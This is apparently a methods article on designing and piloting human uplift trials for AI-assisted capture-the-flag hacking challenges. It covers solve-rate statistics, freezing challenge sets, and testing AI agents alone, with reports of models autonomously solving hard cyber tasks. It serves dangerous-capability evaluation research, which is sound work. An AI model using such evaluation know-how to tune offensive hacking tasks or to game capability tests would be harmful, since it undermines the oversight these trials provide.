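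A reasonable target is about twice as many candidate challenges as the trial needs, since some will fail the pilot. The challenges should also rely on different techniques. Otherwise, one participant's chance familiarity with a technique could decide several results.

Challenges also need to be realistic. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about doubts over the tasks in a cybersecurity study: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Paskov and colleagues also pass on a suggestion to survey domain experts and decision-makers about the tasks before launch. It makes sense to do this before the pilot, so that testers don't spend time on challenges that reviewers later reject.

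### Running the pilot

The pilot should reproduce the control arm as closely as possible. Testers should come from the same recruitment channel as the participants and pass the same skill screening. They should work alone on the trial machine, with the same reference material, pay and time limit. Testers can't join the trial afterwards, so a designer with few recruits has to decide early how many to use in the pilot.

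Testers must also work without AI, which is hard to guarantee. If three of ten secretly use a chatbot, the challenge will look easier than it is, and the trial's control arm may score near zero. Practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' interviews suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" after the session, when people can admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. These measures all work in a pilot too.

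Each tester should receive a random selection of the candidate challenges in a random order, because fatigue would otherwise make whichever challenge comes last look harder. Letting some testers continue for an hour after the official limit is also useful, provided those solves are recorded separately. If several people finish in that hour, a longer session would fix the problem, but if they are still stuck, they probably lack a technique or a tool.

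The flag log records only whether a tester succeeded, so the designer also needs screen recordings or a short interview to find out why people failed. Self-reports can be wrong. In Meta's study, participants recorded their progress through the phases, and the study lead checked the terminal transcripts and removed phases that participants had not actually completed.

### Zero solves out of ten

Small pilots produce wide intervals. If 4 of 10 testers solve a challenge, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from 12 to 74 per cent. If none do, it runs from 0 to 31 per cent. The table shows how often ten testers would all fail at different true success rates:

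| True success rate | Chance that 0 of 10 solve it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 40% | 0.6% |

Zero solves therefore nearly rules out the ideal solve rate of 40 per cent, but it doesn't show that the challenge is impossible. A challenge with a true rate of 20 per cent, which needs only about 120 people per arm, would produce this result about once in nine pilots. One with a true rate of 2 per cent, which needs about 850 per arm, would usually produce it. Telling the two apart by testing alone would take many people, because ruling out a 5 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence requires 59 failures in a row.

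A designer with spare candidates doesn't need to know why nobody in the pilot solved a challenge, because one that 4 of 10 people solved is a better choice either way. If there is no replacement, the competition record can help explain the result. If only 1 per cent of teams solved the challenge, it is probably far too hard, but if a third of teams solved it, zero pilot solves suggests a fault in the setup or a technique that the testers had never seen.

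### Replacing outliers and freezing the set

The designer should write down the selection rule before seeing any results. One simple rule is to keep a challenge if 2 to 8 of 10 testers solve it. This rule would wrongly reject a challenge with a true success rate of 40 per cent about 5 per cent of the time, and wrongly keep one with a true rate of 5 per cent about 9 per cent of the time. If the first round leaves too few challenges, the designer pilots replacements in the same way.

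The first round of piloting also makes replacements easier to choose. Suppose the piloted challenges took testers about eight times as long as the first team at the competition. An unused candidate with a first-solve time of 15 minutes would then take roughly two hours. This estimate is rough, as any estimate from a single multiplier is, but it is based on testers similar to the trial's participants.

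Once the set is complete, the designer freezes the challenge files, server versions, installed tools, hints, time limit and scoring rules. Any later change that affects difficulty requires another pilot.

The AI system needs the same treatment, but the designer has less control over it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal. A designer should ask the provider for a fixed version that will remain available until the last session.

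### The value and cost of timing experts

Timing people directly removes most of the uncertainty about what competition solve times measure. AISI has done this on an unusually large scale, timing human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained hacking tasks. For the rest, it relied on expert estimates, which it acknowledges could be too high or too low.

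A measured time has a known starting point and comes from a known person working under known conditions. Researchers can also use measured times to check experts' estimates. If experts estimate one hour for tasks that turn out to take two, their estimates for similar untimed tasks are probably too low as well.

The main cost is labour, which grows with the length of the task. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and only a few human baselines for them. Timing five experts on each task would take at least 240 hours of skilled work. Good baselines would also be most useful for these tasks, since recent models solve almost all the shorter ones.

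A trial designer can use fewer tester hours because the session limit caps the length of every attempt. If ten testers try each of six challenges, with a two-hour limit per attempt, the pilot takes at most 120 tester hours. The designer also needs to time the kind of people the trial will recruit, whereas AISI times experts to express AI capability in hours of expert work.

### Difficulty for the AI alone

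A pilot without AI shows how much room the control arm leaves for improvement, but not whether the AI will produce that improvement. The designer should therefore also run the AI on every candidate challenge without any human ideas.

The answer can change quickly. In a follow-up, RAND gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than US$20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when processes stopped responding. An AI arm with this agent would have scored near the ceiling instead of the floor.

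Such a result makes an effect easy to detect. If AI access raised the success rate from 2 to 60 per cent, a dozen people per arm would be enough. The table above assumes a modest odds ratio, so it doesn't apply to every trial. The result is harder to interpret, however, because when the AI can do the whole task, a trial mainly measures whether participants hand the task over. That may be what researchers studying novice attackers want to know, but it reveals little about how AI helps a person who is doing some of the work.

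Choosing harder challenges may no longer avoid this with the strongest systems. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Any challenge hard enough to stop such a model would probably leave the control arm with no solves. RAND suggests adding active defenders to future evaluations, which would make them more realistic but much more expensive.

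The AI-only test has to use the same software participants will get. At the university competition Tang and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 11 of the 17 challenges in Claude Code and 3 in the simpler agent from Cybench. On one reverse-engineering challenge, another agent wasted its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display.

The budget for each attempt also affects solve rates. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task every time without the limit. Extra hours sometimes help much less. Anthropic reports that at an invitation-only competition in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days.

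Researchers should run each challenge several times and reset the target machine between runs. In RAND's follow-up, one model used the progress another model had already made on a target, which would make the challenge look easier than it was.

The AI's results alone don't exactly predict how participants in the AI arm will do. Participants can do worse than the AI alone, as most AI-assisted teams at the university event did compared with the best autonomous agent. They can also do better by guiding the AI. When that agent's developers gave it brief hints on the five challenges it had failed, it solved two of them. Testing a few pilot participants with AI access would show which effect is stronger.

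### Six challenges from scoreboard to final set

The following invented example combines the steps. A designer wants four challenges for a trial with novices, who will have two hours for each. The treatment is a small AI model in a chat window. The six candidates come from a 2021 competition, so language models had almost no influence on the results. In that competition, 1,000 teams solved at least one challenge, and the organizers released all six candidates when it began.

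| Challenge | Category | Label | First solve | Teams that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil | Forensics | Easy | 4 min | 720 |
| Bramble | Web | Easy | 9 min | 480 |
| Copper | Cryptography | Medium | 14 min | 310 |
| Dovetail | Reverse engineering | Medium | 35 min | 190 |
| Estuary | Forensics | Hard | 70 min | 90 |
| Flint | Binary exploitation | Hard | 5 h | 12 |

All three measures put the challenges in the same order, apart from ties in the labels. The designer expects Anvil to be too easy and Flint too hard, and guesses that about half of the participants will solve Copper.

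Twenty novices then each try three of the challenges without AI, which gives ten attempts per challenge. A researcher also tests the model ten times on each challenge, passing commands and results back and forth without adding any ideas.

| Challenge | Solved by testers | 95% interval | Solved by the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil | 9 of 10 | 55–100% | 10 of 10 |
| Bramble | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 8 of 10 |
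| Copper | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0 of 10 |
| Dovetail | 4 of 10 | 12–74% | 3 of 10 |
| Estuary | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 1 of 10 |
| Flint | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0 of 10 |

Surprisingly, all ten testers failed to solve Copper. If half of all novices could solve it, that would happen in about one in a thousand pilots. The screen recordings show that eight of the testers found the weakness in the encryption within an hour, but exploiting it required a mathematics package that competition players had on their laptops and the trial machine lacked. The model suggested the right attack in most of its runs, but the researcher couldn't carry it out either.

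The designer could drop Copper but instead installs the package. This changes the challenge, so the first pilot result no longer applies. Ten new testers try the new version, and four solve it. The AI alone solves it in 7 of 10 runs.

Flint has the same pilot result as Copper's first version, but Flint's competition result is consistent with its pilot, since only 12 teams solved it. The designer therefore drops it without looking for a fault. The designer makes Anvil a practice task that doesn't count towards the results, because 9 of 10 testers solved it and AI could hardly improve on that.

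The final set is Bramble, Copper with the package installed, Dovetail and Estuary. Testers solved these in 16 of 40 attempts (40 per cent). The AI alone does better than the testers on two challenges and slightly worse on the other two, so the trial can show what participants gain by following the AI and what happens when they need to contribute something themselves.

The trial needs about 50 people per arm to detect an odds ratio of 2.25, given a correlation of 0.3 between each person's results and the uneven difficulty of the four challenges. The pilot narrows the true average success rate only to between about 25 and 55 per cent. At either end of that range, the required number of participants would rise by less than 15 per cent, so the designer can finalise the set of challenges without running a larger pilot.
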